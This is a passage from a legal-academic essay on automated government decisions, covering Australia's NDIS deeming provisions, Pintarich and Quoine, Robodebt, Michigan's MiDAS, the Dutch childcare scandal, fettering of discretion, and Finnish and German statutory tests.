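The government's main example of a program forming a state of mind is a routine check on claims. Under section 45A, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it was made properly, for instance within the time limit. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so without section 59B(4), a lawyer could argue from *Pintarich* that a program cannot approve a claim, even if it only has to check a date. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, and the Parliament of Australia's memorandum describes handling that many by hand as impossible.

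Section 59B(5), the deeming clause, treats whatever a program does under the chief executive's written arrangement as the chief executive's own action for all purposes. If the action involves discretion, evaluation or a state of mind, the chief executive must first make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and cases outside the list go to a person. For example, a program could approve a piece of equipment if its price is below a threshold, it is on an approved list and it fits the participant's plan.

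There are other safeguards:

- The chief executive must publish each proposed instrument seven days before making it, a requirement that responds to concerns raised in the Senate inquiry.
- Where the law already requires a notice of the action, the notice must inform the person that a program took it.
- The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and must report each year on the kinds of results replaced.
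- People keep whatever rights of appeal they would have had against a human decision.

Under this arrangement, the chief executive forms a view about a type of claim in advance, and the program identifies which claims are of that type. This matters little when the only issue is whether a claim arrived late, but it matters more when the issue is whether a support is reasonable for a particular person, because nobody has considered that person. Deciding in advance how to exercise a discretion also risks fettering it.

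Brennan and colleagues argue that discretion exists to prevent the unfair results that inflexible rules can produce. They contrast checking whether someone appears on a database of citizens with judging whether she is at risk of poverty. Programs do the first well, but the second requires assessing her circumstances. They would generally forbid automating discretion and evaluative judgement, except where doing so clearly benefits the person affected. They also urge Parliament to learn from earlier systems, including Robodebt and an aged-care tool whose results human assessors must accept.

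Their other main objection is to a clause that lets the minister add sections of the act, in theory all of them, to the list for automation. The government answers that it left out sections where it had not yet worked out whether automation was suitable, and that Parliament can disallow later additions. The government is considering automated checks of applicants' age and residence. Georgia van Toorn, an expert on the scheme whom the Parliamentary Library quotes, wants the algorithms, classification rules and training data to be open to scrutiny.

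If the instruments work as the government describes, they remove much of the worry about discretion, because people still make the open-ended judgements. But this depends on the chief executive correctly judging which circumstances are objective. Section 59E also requires the chief executive to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do, but failing to take those steps does not invalidate the program's decisions. The government says that people who rely on thousands of automated decisions a day need certainty, and that courts can still review the decisions. A participant could therefore challenge a refusal as unlawful, but could not overturn it merely by showing that the agency had failed to test its software.

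The act would only partly prevent another *Pintarich*. If a program mistakenly approved a claim under section 59B, the agency could not deny that a decision existed. The chief executive could still replace the approval with a refusal, effective from the original date, but would have to use a legal power openly to do so. Under a note to the section, a program that only sends notices generally doesn't need authorisation. If such a program misreported an official's conclusion, the reasoning in *Pintarich* might still apply.

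### Knowledge in automated contracts

Contract law has dealt differently with decisions that have no mind behind them. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading program "knew", and did so by looking at what its programmer had known.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and few offers remained on it. B2C2's programmer had foreseen that his program might lack the data to calculate a price, so he had given it a default price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed money to trade no longer had enough security, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That was B2C2's default, about 250 times the market price of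 about 0.04 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. Under the common law, a contract can be void if one side is fundamentally mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened.

The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he had realised that the program would trade at such a price only if the other side was mistaken, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They found that he had set the default to protect B2C2 when there was too little data, so they upheld the contracts. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that something had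 gone badly wrong.

The two courts treated the absence of a human decision in opposite ways. The tax office was not bound by its computer's letter because its officer had not reached a conclusion, but Quoine was bound by its computer's trades even though nobody there had wanted to buy ether at that price. In contract law, people are generally bound by what their conduct conveys to others, whatever they privately intended. This rule protects anyone who relies on that conduct. Pintarich had relied on the letter in much the same way, so his late attempt to argue contract was not far-fetched.

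The programmer's knowledge is a reasonable substitute in a case like *Quoine*, where the program mechanically applied a price he had chosen for a situation he foresaw. It would be less useful to a household asking why the council refused it a heating grant. The person who typed the comparison may have worked for a contractor years earlier, with no authority over grants and no knowledge of the household. If a model had learned to set prices itself, the programmer might have made no relevant choice to examine.

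### Missing speakers

Perez argues that the passive voice, nominalisation and deictic neutrality conceal the absence of individual responsibility. The tax office's automatic letter to Pintarich, which Celantano never read, allows a small check of this. In it, the office wrote, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment". No one had agreed to what the letter conveyed, even though the verb is active, the speaker is "we", and a Deputy Commissioner's name appears at the end.

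The impersonal wording about the mistake comes from later letters, which officials sent after considering the case. In August 2015 the office wrote that the first letter "was issued in error", and in May 2016 it told Pintarich, "You were erroneously advised". Neither sentence names the person who made the mistake.

Perez is right that such wording can hide who is responsible, and the office used it where a name would have been embarrassing. But grammar doesn't reliably show whether anybody made a decision. Software can print "we" as easily as a passive verb, and the active sentence "The system refused your claim" mentions no person, although the passive "your claim was refused by the chief executive" does. Leaving out the speaker also hides nothing when the reader can work out who it is. The automatic letter used two nominalisations to warn that "failure to make this payment" might lead to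 "the commencement of legal action", but Pintarich would almost certainly have known who might sue him.

Section 59B(4) also leaves out who acts. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum describes "a state of mind being formed" without saying who forms it. The next subsection names the chief executive, so a lawyer can still find out who is legally responsible. A participant notified that a program took the action may not know who is responsible. Telling her who can change the result would help her more than putting the same notice in the active voice.

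Letters from a single dispute can't show how common such wording is, or whether it makes people more willing to accept a decision. Researchers could test its effect on acceptance by giving people the same decision in different words.

### Responsibility gaps and attribution rules

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, meaning that there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for what they do. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it well enough and foresee what it will do. If the machine changes its own rules as it operates, its makers and users may be unable to do either, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

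Anyone can predict what the heating program will do, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But a responsibility gap can also appear when many people each do a small part of the work. Suppose the councillors never said whether they meant income before or after tax. A lawyer wrote "before tax" in the specification, a contractor coded it faithfully, and a manager started using the program because it had passed its tests. A household that wrongly missed out on the grant might find that each of them had done a reasonable job.

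Defenders of automation can reply that institutions have always made decisions without one person who both intended the result and deserves the blame for it. Institutions rely on attribution rules, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the institution's. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a company's investment managers had secretly used its funds to buy a large stake in another firm. The law required the company to disclose the stake as soon as it knew it held one. The board didn't know about the purchase, but the Privy Council treated a manager's knowledge as the company's.

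Attribution rules can produce a decision that most of the people involved would have rejected. For example, a household might get a grant only if it has a low income and lives in the town, with a panel of three voting on each condition separately.

| | Low income? | Lives in the town? | Would give the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
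| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel's rules make the votes on the conditions decisive, the household gets the grant even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. The grant is still the panel's decision. This is good evidence that a decision can belong to an institution even when most of its members disagree with it, and a deeming provision takes the same idea further.

Attributing a decision to somebody also makes them answerable for it, which means they must explain it, correct it and pay for the harm. They can be answerable without being to blame. It would be unreasonable to blame the head of the disability agency personally for one wrong answer among 660,000 a day, but reasonable to expect the agency to correct it. A household that gets its grant with back payment has most of what it needs, even if nobody was at fault.

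This works only if the person formally responsible can correct mistakes in practice. Under the Australian scheme, only the chief executive can use the special power to replace a program's result, and may not delegate it. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, there would be 66 errors a day. Brennan and colleagues expect backlogs and point out that the bill does not oblige the chief executive to consider a request. Participants can use the ordinary appeal routes where these exist, but the bill creates none for actions that previously had none, so some participants could have no practical way to reach the official responsible.

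Attribution also can't give an institution an understanding that nobody had. In *Meridian* a person knew about the shares, and the law attributed his knowledge to the company. The members of the panel had all looked at the household's application. When the heating program refuses a household with an income of 1,900, the council can adopt the refusal and answer for it, but no one has understood the case. If someone mistyped an income of 1,090 as 1,900, a clerk who knew the household's circumstances might have noticed. To catch such mistakes, the council would need to have an official check refusals before they go out, or give the household an easy way to report an error.

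## Programs that followed unlawful rules

The example so far has assumed that the council was entitled to set an income limit for its heating grant. Suppose instead that the statute funding the scheme promises a grant to every household with a child under five, whatever its income. The program refuses a family with a baby and an income of 1,900. It has compared the numbers correctly, and the comparison matches the council's resolution exactly, but the council had no power to pass that resolution.

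### Where a rule gets its validity

The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued in *Pure Theory of Law* (1934, revised 1960) that facts about what happens can never by themselves establish what ought to happen. A legal rule can therefore be valid only because another valid rule authorised somebody to make it. In one of his examples, a gangster and a tax official each order a man to hand over money. Both want the money and may get it, but only the official's order creates a legal duty, because tax law authorises it. The tax law is valid in turn because the constitution lets the legislature make it. Kelsen ended the chain by assuming that people ought to follow the first constitution, an assumption he called the basic norm.

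Hart traced a similar chain in *The Concept of Law*, starting from a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it, and the order is valid because a statute authorized it. The statute is valid because British courts and officials accept that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart called this standard the rule of recognition. Nothing further makes it valid, and it exists because officials use it.

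On either account, running a program can't make its rules valid, because a run is only something that happened. If Kelsen's gangster automated his demands and sent every victim exactly the demand his rules specified, the victims still wouldn't owe him anything.

Startari's view that a rule is valid because it compiles could fit Hart's account if judges and officials came to treat compilation as their test of law. Compilation would then have legal force because of their practice. If they dropped the test, the same code would still compile, but compiling would no longer make it law.

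Kelsen's theory partly supports the defender, because he thought that an official act which breaks the law usually stands until a body with the power to annul it does so. The family with the baby might therefore have to live with the refusal until a court set it aside. But the refusal would stand in the meantime because the law lets the council decide applications. If a neighbour ran the same program on the same figures, his refusal would have no legal force.

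### How Robodebt raised debts

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while their employers reported a total to the tax office, often for a whole year. The department had long compared the two. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 with the highest risk. Its officers asked for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get fortnightly records from employers.

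Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers. Software sent recipients a letter telling them to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If someone confirmed the figure or didn't reply, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period that the employer had reported. If this average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software raised a debt. The government planned to apply the process to 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

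A worked example with invented figures shows how the average misled. A woman earns 26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of work at 2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, earns nothing, correctly declares this and receives a benefit. The benefit falls by 50 per cent of any income above 150 a fortnight, so for a fortnightly income of x the reduction is

0.5 × (x − 150), if x is more than 150, and otherwise 0.

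Her true income in each benefit fortnight was zero, so she was entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. The software divides 26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned 1,000 in every fortnight. Assuming the benefit was at least 425 a fortnight, it calculates a reduction of 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, which gives a debt of 425 × 13 = 5,525. The software could also add a 10 per cent penalty for failing to report income, which would bring her bill to 6,077.50.

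The error can also favour the recipient. If a man on benefit earns 300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, his benefit should fall by 75. The software averages his earnings to 150 a fortnight, so it calculates no reduction. Glenn found that averaging gave some people a better result and overstated the debts of others. The department had never modelled how many people it would overcharge, or by how much.

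Many recipients resembled the woman in the example. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Glenn describes a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, and the department told him he owed 3,777.43 dollars. After he supplied more detail, the debt fell to zero.

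Confirming the total was an easy mistake, since the letters didn't mention averaging. Others never replied because the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

### Five years of legal advice

Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began.

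| Date | Legal advice or event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warn that averaging may not fit the law, which requires actual fortnightly income | Human Services continues to develop the idea |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells ministers that the plan would need new legislation | Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agrees to its development, including work on legislation |
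| March 2015 | The proposal for Cabinet omits averaging and states that no legislation is needed | Cabinet approves the scheme |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer advises that averaging is permissible "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | The department relies on the advice |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the draft or acts on it |
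| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that averaging can't establish the debt in a court case, *Masterton* | The department recalculates that debt as nil |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone can't prove a debt | The government settles a second case, *Amato* |

New legislation would have had to change the basis for people's benefits years after they had received them. The commission thought it would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

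In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from tax office data. As part of the *Amato* settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The parties had agreed on the outcome, so no judge heard the government defend averaging in a full trial. This hardly weakens the conclusion, since the government's most senior legal adviser had also reached it.

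A class action followed. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them. The commission's totals are slightly lower. The government admitted that it had lacked a proper legal basis for these debts and agreed to refund or cancel them.

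In 2021, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and suspected a blunder more than a conspiracy. The commission later obtained many more documents and found "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that some claimants argued that further evidence had made the 2021 settlement unfair. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the court approved another 548.5 million dollars in June 2026, including 475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants.

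### An inspection that Robodebt passed

A conformity check would have found some faults in the software. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. But averaging was part of the design. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The software would therefore have passed the check on averaging, and a version with the other faults fixed would still have sent the woman in the example a bill for 5,525.

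The office of Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, made a similar check of the system in early 2017. Glenn concluded that the system's rules for calculating debts were comprehensive and that they "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". That passage was about whether the software could handle items such as leave pay and allowances once a recipient had entered the right fortnightly figures. He also found the debts accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. By that standard, even the woman's bill is accurate if the department has only her annual total.

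Glenn explained in the same report that entitlement depends on fortnightly income, which tax office data normally can't show. He recommended that the department warn people about averaging and reconsider who should bear the risk of error. But he left open whether the law allowed the department to raise debts this way. The commission found that his office had seen the 2014 legal advice and decided to leave the question out of the report. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

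The government was relying on the claim that following the rules is enough. An inspector had found that the software calculated correctly from its inputs, and the government treated this finding as if it showed a right to the money.

The program followed its specification, but the premise about lawful origin failed because nobody with power to change the act had authorised averages as proof of debt. Misreading the act played little part at first, since the government's own lawyers had seen the conflict in 2014. The records were also false for anyone like the woman in the example, because "1,000 a fortnight" did not describe any fortnight of her year.

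Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act gave the department legal authority to automate. But no official could lawfully have raised a debt from an average alone, and automating the decision did not expand the department's powers.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud and, in many cases, to decide that it had occurred. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' records. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), it could spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, which created false discrepancies much like Robodebt's. It then sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program made a finding of fraud.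 The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the program had made without human involvement, and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. A wider review found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, and that 44 per cent of some 22,600 findings were still wrong when staff had played a part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed.

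In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

MiDAS had problems with old and corrupted data that a careful test might have caught. But spreading income and treating silence as guilt seem to have been part of the design, so a check that the program followed its rules would probably have passed them. Michigan's fraud penalties were meant for people who had deliberately deceived the agency, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of that. The program's rules therefore defined fraud differently from the law. They also lacked a lawful origin in one respect, because an agency cannot give itself the power to take people's money without proper notice and a chance to respond.

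### When the courts agreed with the rule

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a harder case because the country's highest administrative court had approved the rule. Parents received an allowance for most of the cost of childcare and paid the rest themselves. Under this rule, if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the allowance for the entire year.

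Suppose a year of care cost 10,000 euros. The allowance covered 9,000, and the mother could document paying only 800 of the remaining 1,000. Under the strict reading, she had to repay all 9,000. If the authority had instead covered 90 per cent of the 9,800 in documented costs, her allowance would have been 8,820 and she would have had to repay 180.

The Council of State, which hears final appeals in such cases, upheld the strict reading for years. In October 2019 it held that the law allowed the tax authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. By then the authority had pursued tens of thousands of parents, driving many into serious debt. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

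Software played a smaller role in the Dutch case than in Michigan. A model helped select applications for officials to examine, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and officials handled many of the cases that followed. But a program could easily have applied the all-or-nothing rule, and that program would have passed a conformity check.

Such a program would also have passed a fairly demanding legal check before October 2019. A lawyer would have found a statute, an authority with power to enforce it and a line of judgments supporting the strict reading. If the court was right in 2019, the earlier judgments rested on a misreading of the statute, and the false premise was that the program's rules matched the law. Hart distinguished a final ruling from a correct one, and the earlier judgments had settled each family's case without making the strict reading correct.

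Even if the strict reading was the law until the court changed it, demanding 9,000 euros over a missing 200 would still have been very hard to justify. Kelsen and Hart both held that a rule can be legally valid and morally indefensible, so even a valid rule may not justify the decisions that follow from it.

### Bad laws or bad automation?

A defender can reply that all three cases were failures of government and that automation was incidental. Murphy's declaration on Robodebt gives this some support, because none of its conditions for an invalid debt decision involves a computer. A decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government assumed, based solely on averaged tax data, that the person had more income than they had reported.

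An earlier manual version of the program produced debts with the same legal defect. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, compliance officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies and averaged the tax office's figures themselves if a recipient didn't respond. The department had also averaged income by hand since the 1980s, although its guidelines allowed this only when every other way of finding the actual figures had failed.

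The reply is right that a person applying an unlawful rule does no better than a program. But it also implies that an institution needs lawful rules as well as a system that conforms to them, so conformity isn't enough by itself. The defender could try to avoid this by counting only lawfully made rules as a "formal rule set". That would make the claim more plausible, but checking the software wouldn't show whether it applied to a given system. The government, which had asked its lawyers but hadn't waited for their answer, would still have needed that answer.

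A clerk can't research the statute behind every form, so it is reasonable for a clerk to presume that the rules are lawful until a court decides otherwise. The same presumption might excuse an agency that had taken careful advice and turned out to be wrong. But the Australian government had been advised that the law needed changing and hadn't changed it. Murphy thought it self-evident that a state should make sure it has a proper legal basis before demanding money, particularly from people poorly placed to challenge it.

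The reply also leaves out the effect of automation. Officers had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the department expected the new process to cover about 783,000 in 2016–17. Savings on that scale depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the software routinely applied an unlawful averaging rule that the guidelines had treated as a last resort. The earlier procedures were slower and more expensive, but they had mostly kept the rule out of use. An officer who phoned an employer might have learned that a woman had worked for only half the year, and would then have had no need to use the average.

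### Australia's reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. In the best-known ones on automation, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The framework would include a clear path to review, plain explanations and published business rules. The commission listed technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use for the body to examine. It did not list lawfulness, although publishing the rules would let outside lawyers test whether they are lawful.

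Some lesser-known recommendations more directly address what went wrong in 2015. They would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, and to include any legal advice on that point in the versions that go to ministers. Each proposal would also have to state whether the government's own solicitors had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. If the Robodebt proposal had met these requirements, Cabinet would have seen the 2014 warning.

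Progress on the framework has been slow. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Attorney-General's Department, November 2024) asked for public comments on its design. The paper noted that some existing provisions for automation have detailed safeguards while others have none, and that administrative law applies whether a person or a program decides.

In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a study of 23 agencies allowed to automate decisions. Only four said on their websites that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, and none published guidelines on how they used the technology. In July the government named a framework for automated decisions as one of five AI safety priorities and asked the Attorney-General to lead its development. By then complaints had grown about software that classifies older people's care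 needs, and Parliament was considering wider automation of disability support.

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as one standard for the whole of government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate, let a person override the software in high-risk decisions, and offer a right to fast review.

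Disclosure might have exposed averaging much earlier. Letting officers override results would probably have helped less, because they would still have needed to know that the rule was unlawful, and in 2015 officers were instructed to average. Robodebt's victims already had a right to review. Tribunal members set aside a number of the debts because an average couldn't prove what somebody had earned. The department complied in those cases and didn't appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn that people with the same kind of debt had won.

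## Discretion and cases the rules did not foresee

A lawful rule can also give a result that seems wrong. Suppose the statute does let the council set an income limit, the program matches the resolution, and every figure in the application is accurate. The family usually lives on 1,000 a month, but last month an employer paid 300 in overdue wages, which raised the family's income to 1,300. The program refuses the application, even though the family is no richer over the year than a neighbour who got the same wages on time and qualified.

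If the statute fixes the limit and allows no exceptions, the refusal is the only lawful answer, and the family's complaint is about the rule. But the statute might instead let the council help a household above the limit in exceptional circumstances. The council then has discretion, which is the legal power to choose between outcomes by judging the individual case. The program has applied the limit correctly, but nobody has considered whether to make an exception.

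### Discretion and fettering

An official who has a discretion must be willing to use it. Fettering means unlawfully tying a discretion to a fixed rule, even a sensible one, so that nobody ever considers the individual case.

The High Court of Australia dealt with a similar fault in *Green v Daniels* (1977). Karen Green had left school in Tasmania and applied for unemployment benefit. Under the statute, the department had to ask whether she was out of work, able and willing to work, and taking reasonable steps to find a job. It refused her because of a policy that school-leavers could not qualify until the summer holidays ended. The department had a reason for the policy, since some school-leavers go back to school, but Justice Stephen held that it had to apply the statute's test to Green herself.

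Courts don't expect officials to start afresh with every application. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a British ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it lost its case. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications could develop a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

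On that reasoning, the council could use a program to apply its usual policy to applications. But the program can't take new circumstances into account, because the form has a box for income and none for explaining late wages. If the council has discretion, the family needs a way to reach a person who can make an exception to the limit.

Software can stop officials from using their discretion without anybody intending it. Australian job seekers have to complete certain activities to receive income support. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes how a 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of people who failed to do so. Nobody added this step to the software, which went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials hadn't considered the choice either. Checking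 the cancellations against the software's old specification would have found nothing wrong. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

Putting a person in charge of exceptions doesn't guarantee that anyone will get one, because officials can also apply rules rigidly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) criticised four agencies for "inflexibly applying the law" when people sought compensation or relief from debts.

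### Schauer's defence of rules

When the law leaves no discretion, a defender of the refusal can cite the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he argued that having rules means accepting some wrong results. One of his examples is a restaurant that bans dogs to protect customers from annoyance. Dogs often do annoy people who are eating, but the ban also keeps out a calm old dog that would bother nobody, and it does nothing about noisy children.

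A waiter who lets every placid dog past a "no dogs" sign is deciding for himself what will annoy the customers, as he would have done without the sign, and is no longer following the rule. For Schauer, a rule makes a difference only if people sometimes follow it even when its purpose supports a different decision.

Schauer gives several reasons for wanting such rules. They let people predict what officials will do and plan around it, and they save officials time for other work. They also determine who has power, so that the elected council decides who gets help rather than whichever clerk is on duty. He is less persuaded by the argument that rules treat like cases alike, because a rule can just as easily treat different cases alike, as the council's rule does with late wages.

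His strongest argument for automation is that officials who look for exceptions may make more mistakes than they correct. Suppose that 10,000 households apply for the heating grant, and the income rule gives 300 of them a result that defeats its purpose. Officials who judged every case individually would correct 240 of those 300 results, but would get 4 per cent of the other 9,700 wrong. In a third arrangement, the program decides and officials review cases on request. If 200 of the 300 ask for a review, along with 400 other households, and the officials are as accurate as before, the results (all invented) would be as follows.

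| Arrangement | The rule's wrong results that remain | New mistakes by officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program decides every case | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Officials decide every case | 60 | 388 | 448 |
| Program decides, officials review on request | 140 | 16 | 156 |

With these figures, the program does better than officials who judge every case, even though it gives 300 households a result that makes no sense. But if the officials' error rate were 2 per cent, they would leave only 254 wrong results, fewer than the program alone. The case for strict rules therefore depends on how accurate the officials are. Review on request does best here because the officials concentrate on cases where something may be wrong. It would do less well if the families who most needed an exception didn't know they could ask.

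Aristotle made the classic argument for individual justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, he wrote, so some cases will fall outside what the lawmaker had in mind. Equity means deciding such a case as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. The council presumably wanted to help poor households and never thought about late wages, so an official who granted the family's application would be deciding it as the council would have. The computer scientist Reuben Binns has more recently argued that individual justice requires human judgement, because an algorithm can only treat people according to generalisations.

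Schauer answered that officials generalise too. An official who believes the father because he seems honest and has brought a letter from his employer is relying on beliefs about people who seem honest and about letters from employers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only computers judge people by category. In practice, though, the official can consider the letter even though nobody expected one, while the program can use only facts it has a field for.

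Schauer allowed a decision-maker to set a rule aside if the reasons against following it were unusually strong. A family missing out on a modest heating grant may not be a strong enough reason, but a dying man having to wait ten months for a carer might be.

### Where legislatures draw the line

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) has allowed fully automated administrative decisions if a legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when courts largely defer to its judgment of whether those conditions are met, as in the marking of a state examination.

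A vague word alone doesn't exclude automation under this test. If a court would decide for itself what "household" means, the authority has no margin of assessment, so a program could still decide the case of the widow with a lodger. But section 24 of the same act requires an authority that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports, even if the automated process would have missed them. German tax returns have a free-text field for such facts, and filling it in gives the tax office a reason to have an official handle the return. A similar field could help the family with late wages.

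Finland's test for automating a decision depends more on the case than on the kind of legal power. Parliament added it to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, and Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003) gives the text. Under section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must be based on the applicable law and on processing rules that the authority drew up in advance.

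The Finnish act also contains requirements that no amount of conformity would satisfy:

- A person must be able to demand a correction of any aspect of the decision, free of charge. This doesn't apply if the program granted what the person asked for and nobody else is involved.
- The authority may not use automation to decide the request for correction, so a person has to deal with it.
- The authority must tell the person that it decided the matter automatically, and where to find its formal decision to introduce the automation.

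If the council worked under Finnish law, its program could grant the clear cases by itself. If the council had no power to make exceptions, the program could also refuse the family, who could then ask an official to check the refusal. If the council did have that power, an official would have to consider the late wages before the program could finish the case. Cases that need consideration are hard to notice, because an income of 1,300 looks the same on the form whatever the reason for it.

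Australia has no general statutory test, but the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, issued an *Instructor Guidance Note* in March 2026. The note warns agencies that Senate committees will ask whether a program may make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether it could fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" to decisions that someone should make on the merits of each case. An agency that wants to automate such decisions should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department, and the legislation must name, by position, the person ultimately responsible. The note does not ban such automation, and Parliament has since allowed some discretions to be automated under section 59B of the NDIS amendment.

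All three approaches start from the discretion the law leaves, so they give little protection when the legislature leaves none. A program can then apply a rigid formula without fettering anyone's discretion. Australia's new system for funding older people's care at home leaves almost no discretion.

### How the aged-care tool sets a funding level

The Australian government began its Support at Home program in November 2025. The program has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

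An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about matters such as mobility, cognition and daily living. Depending on the person's condition, the assessor may also use some of the tool's 11 built-in clinical tests. According to Aged Care Insite, the software converts the answers into scores and applies rules to those scores to select a level. A separate algorithm decides how urgently the person needs help, which affects how long they wait.

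The funding algorithm has three layers. In documents that the health department released under freedom of information law, together with Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2025), officials describe them as follows:

1. What the person is able to do.
2. How well existing help already meets the person's needs.
3. "Compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

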